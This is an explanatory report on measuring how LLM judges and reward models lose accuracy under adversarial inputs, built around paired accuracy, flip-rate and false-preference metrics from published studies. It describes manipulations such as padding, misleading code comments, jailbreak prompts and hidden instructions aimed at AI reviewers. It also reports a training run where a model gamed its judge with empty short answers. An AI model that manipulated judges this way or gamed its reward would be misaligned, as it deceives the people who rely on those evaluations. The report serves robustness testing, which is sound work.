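# Measuring how far LLM judges degrade under adversarial inputs

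## What an LLM judge is and how its accuracy is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades outputs, usually from other AI systems, or picks the better of two. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, such as counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work badly on open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

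That figure is for ordinary text. A writer can alter text to mislead the judge, and a judge that does well on ordinary text may do much worse on altered text. To measure the drop, a tester needs to know what kind of verdict the judge gives and have a set of items with reliable correct answers.

### Three ways of judging

Zheng and colleagues described three setups, which developers can combine. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and gives a score or a label such as "safe". In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution and checks the answer against it.

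Surveys tend to sort judges by how many texts they evaluate at once. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the set of texts under evaluation, C is the context (instructions, criteria, examples) and R is the verdict. Evaluation is pointwise if X contains one text, pairwise if it contains two, and listwise if it contains more, in which case the verdict can be a ranking. C can include a reference solution in any of these settings.

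Comparing every pair of systems becomes impractical as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scores for single answers can miss small differences, and they may shift when the judge model changes. A reference solution helps when the judge might get the problem wrong by itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders, and it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution, it did so in 3 of 20. The test was small, and the model is now old.

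The same judge can reach different verdicts in different setups. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) notes that a judge may score answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet prefer B when it reads them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. So testing a model in one setup gives only weak evidence about how it performs in another.

### Where the verdicts go

Some leaderboards rank systems using an LLM judge's verdicts. On AlpacaEval, for example, a judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed reference system, and systems that win more often rank higher.

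Others become training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and changes so as to earn more. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a version in which the judge sees a question, a reference answer and the model's response, and replies yes or no. A yes is worth a reward of 1 and a no is worth 0. For tasks without a checkable answer, the judge scores the response against a list of criteria called a rubric, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes as a standard training method. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

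judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score can be modeled as the sum of an answer's true quality and a bias term, which covers things like a tendency to score long or flattering answers higher. Training a model to increase this score can raise the bias term without improving true quality, which researchers call reward hacking.

A third use is safety testing. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it should refuse, and a jailbreak test can yield far more responses than people have time to read. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore relies on a group of LLM judges, which its developers chose and tuned using 859 human-labelled responses. Companies also run safety judges as filters on deployed systems.

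All of these uses give somebody a reason to mislead the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists exams, model benchmarks, code competitions and content moderation as settings where a writer gains from a better verdict than the text deserves. In scientific publishing, reporters for Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) with hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

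A model can produce adversarial inputs without anyone intending to deceive the judge. In one training run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the model drifted into giving very short responses with no reasoning, because the judge kept marking them correct.

### Testing a judge against known labels

A labelled benchmark is a set of items, each labelled in advance with the correct verdict. The tester hides the labels, runs the judge on every item and counts how often its verdict matches the label. Three such benchmarks appear repeatedly in research on LLM judges.

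- Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected 2,985 prompts across chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. They built it for reward models, which score each answer separately, and a model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing earns 50%.
- Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, made 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one objectively correct and one objectively incorrect answer. The same model wrote both answers, which limits differences in style, and the judge sees each pair in both orders.
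- Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, assembled 300 prompts and responses to test safety judges: 200 from jailbreak attempts and 100 from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak responses, with about 95% agreement, and the majority decided.

When a judge grades single outputs as good or bad, there are four possible outcomes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested several safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 safe responses from the JailbreakBench set. The table shows how often each outcome occurred for one of these judges, which the makers of HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, had trained to spot harmful responses. The counts are calculated from the error rates the paper reports for that judge.

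| | Judge passes the output | Judge fails the output |
|---|---|---|
| Good output (right answer or safe text) | correct acceptance: 39 | false rejection: 11 |
| Bad output (wrong answer or harmful text) | false acceptance: 6 | correct rejection: 44 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (39 + 44) / 100 = 83%. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge passes, 6 / 50 = 12%. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it fails, 11 / 50 = 22%. Each of the two error rates has its own denominator, and accuracy depends on the mix. If b is the share of bad outputs in the set, then

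accuracy = 1 − [b × false acceptance rate + (1 − b) × false rejection rate]

On the full JailbreakBench set, which has 110 harmful and 190 safe items, Meta's Llama Guard agreed with the human labels 72.0% of the time. It passed 60.9% of the harmful items and failed 9.0% of the safe ones. A judge that passed every item would have agreed with the labels 63% of the time. If only one item in ten were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same, Llama Guard's accuracy would rise to about 86%, but it would still pass most of the harmful items.

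In a pairwise comparison where the judge must choose one of two answers, it can only err by picking the worse one. The false-preference rate is how often it does this.

### "Positive" has two meanings

Papers usually report false positives and false negatives, but "positive" means correct in answer grading and harmful in safety judging. In answer grading, Zhao and colleagues report false positive rates as high as 80%, where a false positive is a worthless answer that the judge accepted. In safety judging, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) states that a jailbreak is the positive class, and Eiras and colleagues' false negative rate is the share of unsafe text that a judge calls safe.

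| Published term | In answer grading | In safety judging |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | wrong answer marked correct (false acceptance) | safe text marked harmful (false rejection) |
| False negative | right answer marked wrong (false rejection) | harmful text marked safe (false acceptance) |

False positive rates in the two fields measure opposite errors. From here on, this report uses "acceptance" and "rejection", which mean the same thing in both fields, in place of the older terms.

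### Difficulty, style and manipulation

A judge can be wrong without being attacked, most obviously because the item is hard. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56.6% for GPT-4o and 80.9% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, with no attack on either. They describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than guessing, which is a little harsh because a judge scores no point if it changes its choice when the answers are swapped. A judge that guessed independently each time and never declared a tie would get about 25%.

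Newer judges do much better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists JudgeBench scores as high as 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for Qwen 3.6-27B. All of the paper's JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a total of 154 pairs, the size of the benchmark's knowledge category, so they probably cover only that category. RewardBench also became easy, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced new human-written prompts on which models score about 20 points lower.

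Changes in style that are not attacks also cause errors. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses in a storytelling tone. Human annotators gave every rewritten text the same label as the original, but the HarmBench judge's false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 36%. Meta's LLaMA Guard 3 instead became somewhat stricter, rejecting 18% of the safe texts, up from 12%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under jailbreak attack. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance, even though the attacks targeted the models and weren't designed to exploit a judge. The labels cover only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over all responses would probably be higher.

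One attack in that work can benefit from a judge's mistakes even though nobody set out to mislead the judge. The attack generates up to 10,000 responses per request and keeps one that the judge flags as harmful. The more responses it generates, the more likely the judge is to wrongly flag a harmless one, which makes the attack look more successful than it was.

Eiras and colleagues also tested judges against deliberate manipulation, in which someone alters the text to change the verdict. WildGuard was the most accurate of their four judges on the original items, at 93%, with a false acceptance rate of 2%. Under an attack that pads the response with harmless text, it passed all 50 harmful responses as well as all 50 safe ones, so its accuracy was 50%. The HarmBench judge was ten points less accurate on the original items, but its false acceptance rate stayed at 12% under the same attack. High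 accuracy on ordinary items is therefore poor evidence that a judge will resist manipulation.

A tester who looks only at altered items cannot tell which errors the attack caused, and will blame it for errors the judge would have made anyway.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the usual threat model for LLM judges, the attacker controls only the text they submit. Li, Xu and colleagues call attacks of this kind "content-author attacks". The attacker can put anything in their own submission, but cannot edit the judge's instructions or parameters, intercept data in transit, or see rival answers in a pairwise comparison. Digital signatures and encryption do not prevent these attacks, because the misleading text comes from the authorised author.

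*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) sets the same limit for judges that grade images. The attacker may alter the image but not the reference text, the safety policy or the evaluation procedure.

Threat models differ much more in what the attacker knows. In the image work, the attacker has read the reference text, the policy and the procedure, and has varying degrees of access to the judge model. Li, Xu and colleagues include attackers who rely on indirect cues such as returned scores, and others who have the judge's prompt and scoring rules and can search for the most effective wording. A judge that resists the first kind of attacker may fail against the second, so a robustness figure means little unless the tester says which kind was used.

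Because an attacker can change only the answer being judged, the question, the reference, the judge's instructions and any rival answer stay the same. A tester can therefore run the judge on the same items before and after the change and calculate the accuracy drop by subtracting the second accuracy from the first.

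## Degradation as a change between paired inputs

The tester runs the judge on each item before and after an attack and compares both verdicts with the same label. The judge's settings and the order of the answers must stay the same in both runs, or the gap between the results will not measure degradation alone. Using the same label assumes that the attack doesn't change which label is correct, and the tester needs to check this separately.

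The items have to match because judges are much less accurate on some kinds of item than on others. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's judge Self-taught Evaluator, which picked the better answer in 92% of all clean pairs but in only 84% of the clean maths pairs. Swapping the formats of the two maths answers lowered its accuracy to 79%, a drop of 5 points. Subtracting 79% from the overall 92% would give 13 points, 8 of which would have nothing to do with the change of format.

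Excluding items can also break the match between runs. An attack may make a judge return something other than a verdict, and if the tester deletes those items from the attacked run only, the two runs no longer cover the same items. The deleted items may also be the ones where the attack did the most damage. It is safer to count unreadable verdicts as errors in both runs. Wu and colleagues do, however, exclude items that the alteration failed to change, since these would only dilute the drop.

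### The paired table

Each item gets two verdicts, and each verdict is right or wrong, so an item has four possible outcomes. The table below uses invented data for 1,000 items. The judge chooses the better of two answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| | Right on attacked input | Wrong on attacked input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean input | 730 | 120 (harmful flips) | 850 |
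| Wrong on clean input | 30 (lucky flips) | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The judge's accuracy falls from 85% to 76%. There are several ways to express that change.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 85% − 76% | 9 points | How many more errors does the judge make per 100 items? |
| Relative drop | 9 / 85 | 10.6% | By what fraction does the number of right verdicts shrink? |
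| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 9 / (85 − 50) | 25.7% | How much of the judge's advantage over guessing is gone? |
| Harmful flip rate | 120 / 850 | 14.1% | If the judge gets a clean item right, how likely is the attack to turn it wrong? |
| Total flip rate | (120 + 30) / 1,000 | 15% | How often does the verdict change at all? |

All five results describe the same judge under the same attack. One could accurately say that the attack degraded the judge by 9% or by 26%, so a percentage is of little use without its formula.

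The accuracy drop is a net figure. If b is the number of harmful flips, c the number of lucky flips and n the number of items, then

accuracy drop = (b − c) / n

total flip rate = (b + c) / n

Here the judge loses 120 right verdicts and gains 30, for a net loss of 90. The net loss would also be 90 with 90 harmful flips and no lucky ones, or with 240 harmful and 150 lucky. Accuracy would fall from 85% to 76% in both cases, but the total flip rate would be 9% in the first and 39% in the second. Nobody can work out the flip counts from two published accuracies, so a tester who wants them has to keep both verdicts for each item.

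Lucky flips also explain the gap between the relative drop and the harmful flip rate. Both divide by the 850 items that the judge first got right, but only the relative drop subtracts the 30 lucky flips. The harmful flip rate is the better guide to a single case, such as the risk that an attack reverses a correct verdict on one exam script, because lucky flips on other scripts do not reduce that risk. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) likewise defines a model as unstable on a pair of answers only if it ranks them correctly before the alteration and incorrectly afterwards.

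Attacking only the items that the judge got right saves computation and gives the correct harmful flip rate, but it leaves the lower row of the table empty. If the tester then assumes that the other 150 items stay wrong, attacked accuracy comes out at 73% instead of 76%, and the drop at 12 points instead of 9.

### Adjusting for chance

Since guessing would earn 50%, a fall from 85% to 76% uses up more of the judge's skill than the raw figures suggest. The adjusted measure is

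share of above-chance accuracy lost = (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance accuracy)

WildGuard, the safety judge that passed every response under the padding attack described earlier, fell from 93% to 50% accuracy. Because 50% is chance level, it lost all of its above-chance accuracy, though its relative drop of 46% could be misread as meaning that about half its ability survived.

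The result depends heavily on the chance level. GPT-4o's 56.6% on JudgeBench is 6.6 points above chance if chance is 50%, but 31.6 points above if chance is 25%, as it is under the benchmark's two-order scoring. A 5-point drop would be 76% of its advantage over chance in the first case and 16% in the second. When clean accuracy is close to chance, the denominator is so small that minor changes in accuracy change the result a lot.

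The loss can also exceed 100% of a judge's margin above chance. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, misleading comments in computer code cut a small reward model's accuracy from 96% to 10%. The model had been 46 points above chance and lost 86 points, or 187% of that margin. Guessing would have got half the pairs right, so the model was following the comments.

### Changes too small to flip a verdict

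Some judges give each answer a numerical score, and the better answer can lose most of its lead without losing the comparison. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measure this for reward models. They convert the difference between the two scores into a probability that the model prefers the better answer:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of better answer − score of worse answer))

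Some researchers calculate a judge's confidence on each pair before and after an alteration, and average the differences. Suppose the confidence falls from 95% to 55% on every pair. No verdicts flip and accuracy doesn't drop, but a slightly stronger alteration could reverse every verdict. The average is therefore more sensitive than a count of flips. It is also harder to interpret, because it includes drops such as 99% to 90%, which might never change a verdict.

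Whether such changes matter depends on how the judge is used. A leaderboard that counts only wins is unaffected until a verdict flips. Training uses the score itself, and Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed the scores drastically while having little effect on accuracy. They suggest this could destabilise training.

### Consistency and correctness

Some studies measure only whether the verdict stays the same. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six LLM judges for 12 kinds of bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers with citations. For most of these they report a "robustness rate":

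robustness rate = number of items with the same verdict before and after the alteration / number of items

The formula doesn't take the correct answer into account. A judge that always picks the answer shown first scores 100% under any alteration that keeps the order the same, even though it is right only half the time if the better answer comes first in half the pairs. Its accuracy drop is also zero, so the problem shows up in its clean accuracy but not in either of these figures.

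In the invented data, the judge gives the same verdict on 850 of the 1,000 items: 730 right both times and 120 wrong both times. Its robustness rate is therefore 85%. That happens to equal its clean accuracy, but the two groups of 850 items are different. (Adding the two unchanged cells works only if there are two possible verdicts. If the judge can also declare a tie, it may move from one wrong verdict to another.)

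*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports consistency alongside a stricter measure, the share of items the judge gets right both times. The table gives the paper's results when the answers change position.

| Judge | Same verdict both times | Right both times | Same wrong verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% |
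| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% |

The choice of column hardly matters for the strongest judge in the table, but GPT-4o-mini's consistency of about 81% includes items that it consistently gets wrong, which make up a fifth of all items. Consistency therefore overstates the performance of weak judges most, and these are the judges a tester most needs to identify.

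The strict measure also has a weakness, because it mixes ordinary errors with degradation. A judge that is right on 73% of clean items and never changes its verdicts under attack scores 73%. A judge that is right on every clean item but gets 27% of them wrong under attack has the same score, even though only this second judge has degraded.

A judge should sometimes change its verdict when the input changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for LLM judges, includes edits that preserve meaning, which should leave the verdict unchanged, and edits that change the correct label, which should flip it. One of Ye and colleagues' tests introduces faulty reasoning into an answer and counts an unchanged verdict as robust. GPT-4o's robustness rate on it is 98.4%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reuses the test but scores it the opposite way, arguing that breaking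 the reasoning of one answer leaves the other answer as the better one, so a judge that notices the fault should change its verdict. Scored that way, GPT-4o would fail almost every time.

### Flips without an attack

An LLM's output is usually partly random, so a judge can give different verdicts on identical input. To account for this, Ye and colleagues ran each judge twice on unaltered items and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same, which they call the consistency rate.

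One of their tests shows why this baseline matters. They tested whether judges change their verdicts when they see the names of the models that wrote the answers. GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.2% of its verdicts when it saw the names and 14.4% when they ran the unaltered items again. There's therefore no sign that the names had any effect, though the 14.2% alone would look like a substantial bias. By contrast, GPT-4o changed 30.1% of its verdicts when the answers were emotionally worded and only 0.2% on repetition.

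*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* calls the difference between these two rates the "excess":

excess = flip rate under the alteration − flip rate under repetition

The excess is 29.9 points for GPT-4o and slightly below zero for GPT-4-Turbo. It can understate the alteration's effect on an inconsistent judge, because random changes sometimes cancel changes that the alteration caused.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) sets its baseline with more runs. It runs each judge ten times on the same input, then ten more times with a different random string added to the judge's instructions. The rate at which the verdict stays the same serves as a floor for the other tests. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) recommends publishing this run-to-run variation, which it calls jitter, beside any flip figure. Its flip measure for GPT-5.4-mini was 3.2% on one dataset and −2.9% on another, and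 it attributes the negative result to higher jitter in the second dataset.

When a judge is randomly inconsistent, two runs on the same clean items still have the same expected accuracy, so on average they produce as many harmful flips as lucky ones. These flips cancel in the accuracy drop but not in the harmful flip rate or the total flip rate, which will both be above zero even without an attack. A single experiment can still produce an uneven split by chance, so deciding whether a split of 120 against 30 is due to more than chance takes a statistical test on the same table.

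### The design of reWordBench

The most detailed set of paired results for reward models comes from reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues at Meta and MIT built by altering RewardBench. They applied 28 transformations, which fall into three groups:

- nine template edits, such as extra punctuation, irrelevant text and simple ciphers
- ten imitations of everyday noise, including paraphrases, round-trip translation, speech-recognition errors and typos
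- nine edits aimed at one subject, covering code, maths and safety

They designed the edits by hand, without tuning them against any particular model. They expect attacks tuned to a model to do more damage, so the drops are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

An ideal model would give an answer the same score before and after a change that preserves its meaning. Few edits preserve everything, though. Wrapping an answer in quotation marks leaves the meaning alone but arguably makes the style worse, which could justify a lower score. Wu and colleagues therefore look at the ranking of the two answers. If both gain quotation marks, both suffer equally, and the better one should still win. In symbols, with x for the prompt, y_w for the better answer, y_l for the worse one, and a prime for the altered version, they expect that

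score(x, y_w) > score(x, y_l) exactly when score(x′, y_w′) > score(x′, y_l′)

Read literally, this criterion requires consistency, so a flip from a wrong verdict to a right one violates it just as the reverse does. But they report the drop in accuracy, where the two kinds of flip cancel each other, so the published drops can hide violations of their own criterion.

They micro-average the drop, pooling all the altered pairs and weighting each equally. Not every transformation suits every pair. Minification, for example, isn't useful for a poem. A chat pair is eligible for 19 of the 28 transformations, so it can enter the pool up to 19 times. Paraphrasing is only one of those 19, so it has little influence on the total. One model lost 5.0 points on paraphrased chat pairs and 15.9 on the other transformations, and its overall chat drop was 15.3.

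### What happened to the leading reward models

Wu and colleagues started with ten publicly available models near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, and later added GPT-4o. Seven of the ten score each answer separately. The other three are language models that see both answers and choose between them, so they are LLM judges in the usual sense. The table shows some of the results, with drops calculated before rounding.

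| Transformation | Model | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |
| Swapped maths answer formats | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% | 23 points |
| Misleading code comments | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% | 86 points |
| Jailbreak prompt | Self-taught Evaluator 70B | 91% | 8% | 82 points |
| Same jailbreak prompt | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 89% | 3 points |
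| Same neutral-to-negative comment on both code answers | QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 70% | 91% | −22 points |

Being large did not make a judge robust. The two 70B judges had almost the same clean accuracy on the safety pairs, but one jailbreak prompt made one of them far less accurate and barely affected the other. Rankings on clean inputs often changed too. The best of the seven scoring models on the original RewardBench was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 transformations.

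The drop in the last row is negative because accuracy rose by 22 points. This is not evidence of robustness, since at least 22% of the verdicts must have changed in response to a comment that was identical for both answers and should have made no difference. A tester who averaged this result with a 22-point drop elsewhere would get zero and might conclude that the model was stable.

These models are now two years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's best judges would perform. The figures are still useful for showing how the measures behave on real data.

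### When the drop misleads

Wu and colleagues also trained three reward models of their own. The standard model learned from human-scored answers. A second model, the "data augmentation" version, also learned from paraphrases of those answers, each with the same score as the original. The regularized model received a penalty whenever it scored an answer and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score of answer − human score)² + α × (score of answer − score of paraphrase)²

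The coefficient α, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy on the original and transformed pairs for each RewardBench category.

| Category | Model | Original | Transformed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Data augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | Regularized | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
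| | Data augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | Regularized | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | Data augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| | Regularized | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | Data augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Regularized | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

Even for a single model, the choice of measure changes which category looks worst. The standard model's accuracy drops most in Reasoning, by 20.7 points, which is 57% of its advantage over chance. In Chat Hard its accuracy drops by 16.6 points, but it started only 20.6 points above chance, so it lost 81% of its advantage.

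The regularized model has the smallest drop in every category. It is also the most accurate on transformed pairs in Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, but not in Safety. There, its accuracy drops by 5.8 points to 73.1%, while the standard model's drops by 9.2 points to 75.3%. Choosing between the two by the size of the drop would mean picking the one that makes more mistakes on Safety pairs, both original and transformed.

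The regularized model still looks more robust under two other formulas, even though it is less accurate. Its relative drop is 7.4%, compared with 10.9% for the other model, and it loses 20% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 27%.

The reason is that a drop can shrink in two ways. A model can do better on altered inputs, or it can do worse on clean ones:

reduction in drop = accuracy lost on clean inputs + accuracy gained on altered inputs

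In Safety, the regularized model is 5.7 points worse than the standard model on the original pairs and 2.2 points worse on the transformed ones, so its drop is smaller only because it starts from a lower level. Lower starting accuracy also explains part of the headline result for Chat Hard, where regularization cuts the drop roughly in half. About 4.2 points of that reduction come from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and 3.6 from higher accuracy on the transformed ones.

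Wu and colleagues point out that a perfectly robust model of low quality would be useless, and they recommend reading the drop together with accuracy on the transformed pairs. They suspect that the Safety result arose because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. On paraphrases alone, the regularized model's Safety accuracy is about 75% and the standard model's about 73%, so it did improve on the kind of change it had trained on, but it falls behind on the other transformations.

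Accuracy on altered inputs is not enough by itself either, because most judges will see a mixture. If a share p of the inputs is altered in these ways, overall accuracy is

clean accuracy − p × accuracy drop

For Chat, the standard model is more accurate when p is below about 42%, and the regularized model is more accurate above that. The crossover is at about 53% for Chat Hard and 35% for Reasoning. For Safety, the standard model is more accurate at every value of p. A reader needs both the clean and attacked accuracy to work this out, so a tester should publish both along with the drop.

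Some trade-offs look much better when both accuracy levels are reported. Wu and colleagues varied α while testing the model on prompts with distracting text. With no penalty, accuracy fell from 85.5% on ordinary inputs to 28.2% on distracting ones. With α at 20, it fell from 80.2% to 72.0%. The penalty lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on ordinary inputs and raised it by 43.8 points on distracting ones, a trade-off that most users who expect distracting text would accept.

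### A later reconstruction

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a training method called Crome on a rebuilt version of reWordBench. The original data were not public, so they recreated the benchmark from its description, using newer models to produce the paraphrases, translations and speech errors. They report results on 23 transformations. The table gives average accuracy for models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B, comparing ordinary training with Crome and with RRM, an earlier method for making reward models robust. The last column is calculated from the other two.

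| Type of model | Training | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both answers | Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% | 21.3 |
| | RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| | Crome | 87.8% | 72.7% | 15.1 |
| Scores each answer separately | Ordinary | 79.1% | 61.5% | 17.7 |
| | RRM | 83.5% | 65.7% | 17.8 |
| | Crome | 85.5% | 69.8% | 15.7 |

The large losses reappear with different training data, base models and newly generated transformations, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of the original test set. However, the differences are only rough estimates of a paired drop, because the RewardBench and reWordBench averages weight the items differently. Some of each drop may come from that difference in weighting.

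Among the models that score answers separately, RRM is the opposite of the Safety case. It loses 0.1 points more than the ordinarily trained model, so it is no improvement if judged only by the drop. But it is over 4 points more accurate on both benchmarks, so there would be little reason to prefer the ordinary model.

Srivastava and colleagues also report relative drops of 19.78% for Crome and 21.54% for RRM in the version that sees both answers. Their accuracies imply a similar drop for RRM, 21.6%, but only 17.2% for Crome. The discrepancy makes Crome, their own method, look worse than it should, so it is probably an oversight or a different way of averaging. Readers can spot it only because the paper prints both accuracies behind each drop.

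## False preference when a judge compares two answers

To measure how often a judge prefers the worse of two answers, a tester needs pairs with a known better answer:

false-preference rate = pairs in which the judge picks the worse answer / all pairs with a known better answer

This measure has no standard name, so readers have to identify it by its formula. Zheng and colleagues call it a failure rate, and Li, Xu and colleagues report nearly the same thing as a pairwise attack success rate. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures how easily 12 biases sway a judge, and abbreviates its figure to BSR.

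### Three rates from one experiment

In the invented data from the previous section, the judge's false-preference rate under attack is 24%, which is 9 points above its clean rate. This increase equals the accuracy drop. Among pairs the judge first judged correctly, the false-preference rate under attack is 14.1%, which equals the harmful flip rate. Both equalities depend on the judge always naming a winner.

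The rate under attack measures how often the judge gets an attacked comparison wrong, but a judge unaffected by the attack could also have a rate of 24%.

Many attack results give only the rate under attack. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* is more helpful because it also reports the same judges' accuracy on the unaltered data.

### The 2023 padding test

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with MT-Bench, their set of 80 open-ended questions. They chose 23 answers that contained a numbered list and made each list longer by repeating its content in other words. The judge then compared each padded answer with the original and failed if it preferred the padded one.

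| Judge | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | 73% to 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | 73% to 98% |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 23 | 8.7% | 2% to 27% |

The intervals were calculated for this report with Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples. They show the range of true failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. GPT-4 clearly failed less often on padded answers than the other two judges, but 23 answers are too few to tell whether it would fail one time in 50 or one time in four.

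As a control, Zheng and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, and the judges always declared a tie. If this control is used as the clean run, the clean false-preference rate is zero and all three versions of the rate are equal. But the control is easy, because a judge can detect that two texts are identical without assessing either. A harder control would use two answers of equal quality in different words.

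These judges are long out of date. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer ones and found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). They contrast this with the large length effects in research from 2023. But they tested ordinary answers, so their result is only indirect evidence about deliberate padding.

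### Ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts

A tie was an acceptable verdict in the padding test, because the padded answer contained the same information as the original. If one answer is known to be better, a tie is an error, but it isn't a false preference. The accuracy drop and the excess can then differ a lot. Suppose a judge gives these verdicts on 100 pairs:

| | Better answer | Tie | Worse answer |
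|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Attacked | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Accuracy falls by 25 points while the false-preference rate stays at 10%, because the judge now declares ties where it used to pick the better answer. Whether the attack does any harm depends on how ties are scored. If a leaderboard counts a tie as half a win, the attacker gains a lot.

Deleting the ties would make the comparison more misleading. The false-preference rate would appear to rise from 10 of 95 pairs (10.5%) on clean input to 10 of 70 (14.3%) under attack, even though the judge picked the worse answer 10 times in both runs. It is better to keep every pair in the denominator and publish four counts for each run: better answer, worse answer, tie, and no usable verdict. Only the second count goes into the numerator of the false-preference rate, but the last three all count against accuracy.

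Refusals are worth counting separately from garbled output where the tester can tell them apart. A refusal is useful when the judge declines to rule because it detected the manipulation, provided that someone then reviews the pair. The rate of garbled output can also vary by judge and prompt. With one of Zheng and colleagues' prompts, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each returned the wrong format in 3.8% of cases, and GPT-4 never did.

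When Norman and colleagues calculate how often a judge matches the human label, they leave out pairs that human labellers called a tie. These pairs have no known better answer, and the exclusion doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, so a tester can remove the same pairs from the clean and attacked runs.

Allowing a judge to declare ties also affects measures of consistency. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates strict reversals, in which the judge prefers the other answer after the two swap positions, from total disagreement, which also includes changes between a tie and a preference. These measures are equal if the judge has no tie option. A reversal rate from a judge that could declare ties is therefore not comparable with one from a judge that had to choose an answer.

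### Why each pair needs both orders

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, then asking judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65% of cases, favoured the first position in 30%, and favoured the second in 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent in 23.8% and favoured the first position in 75%.

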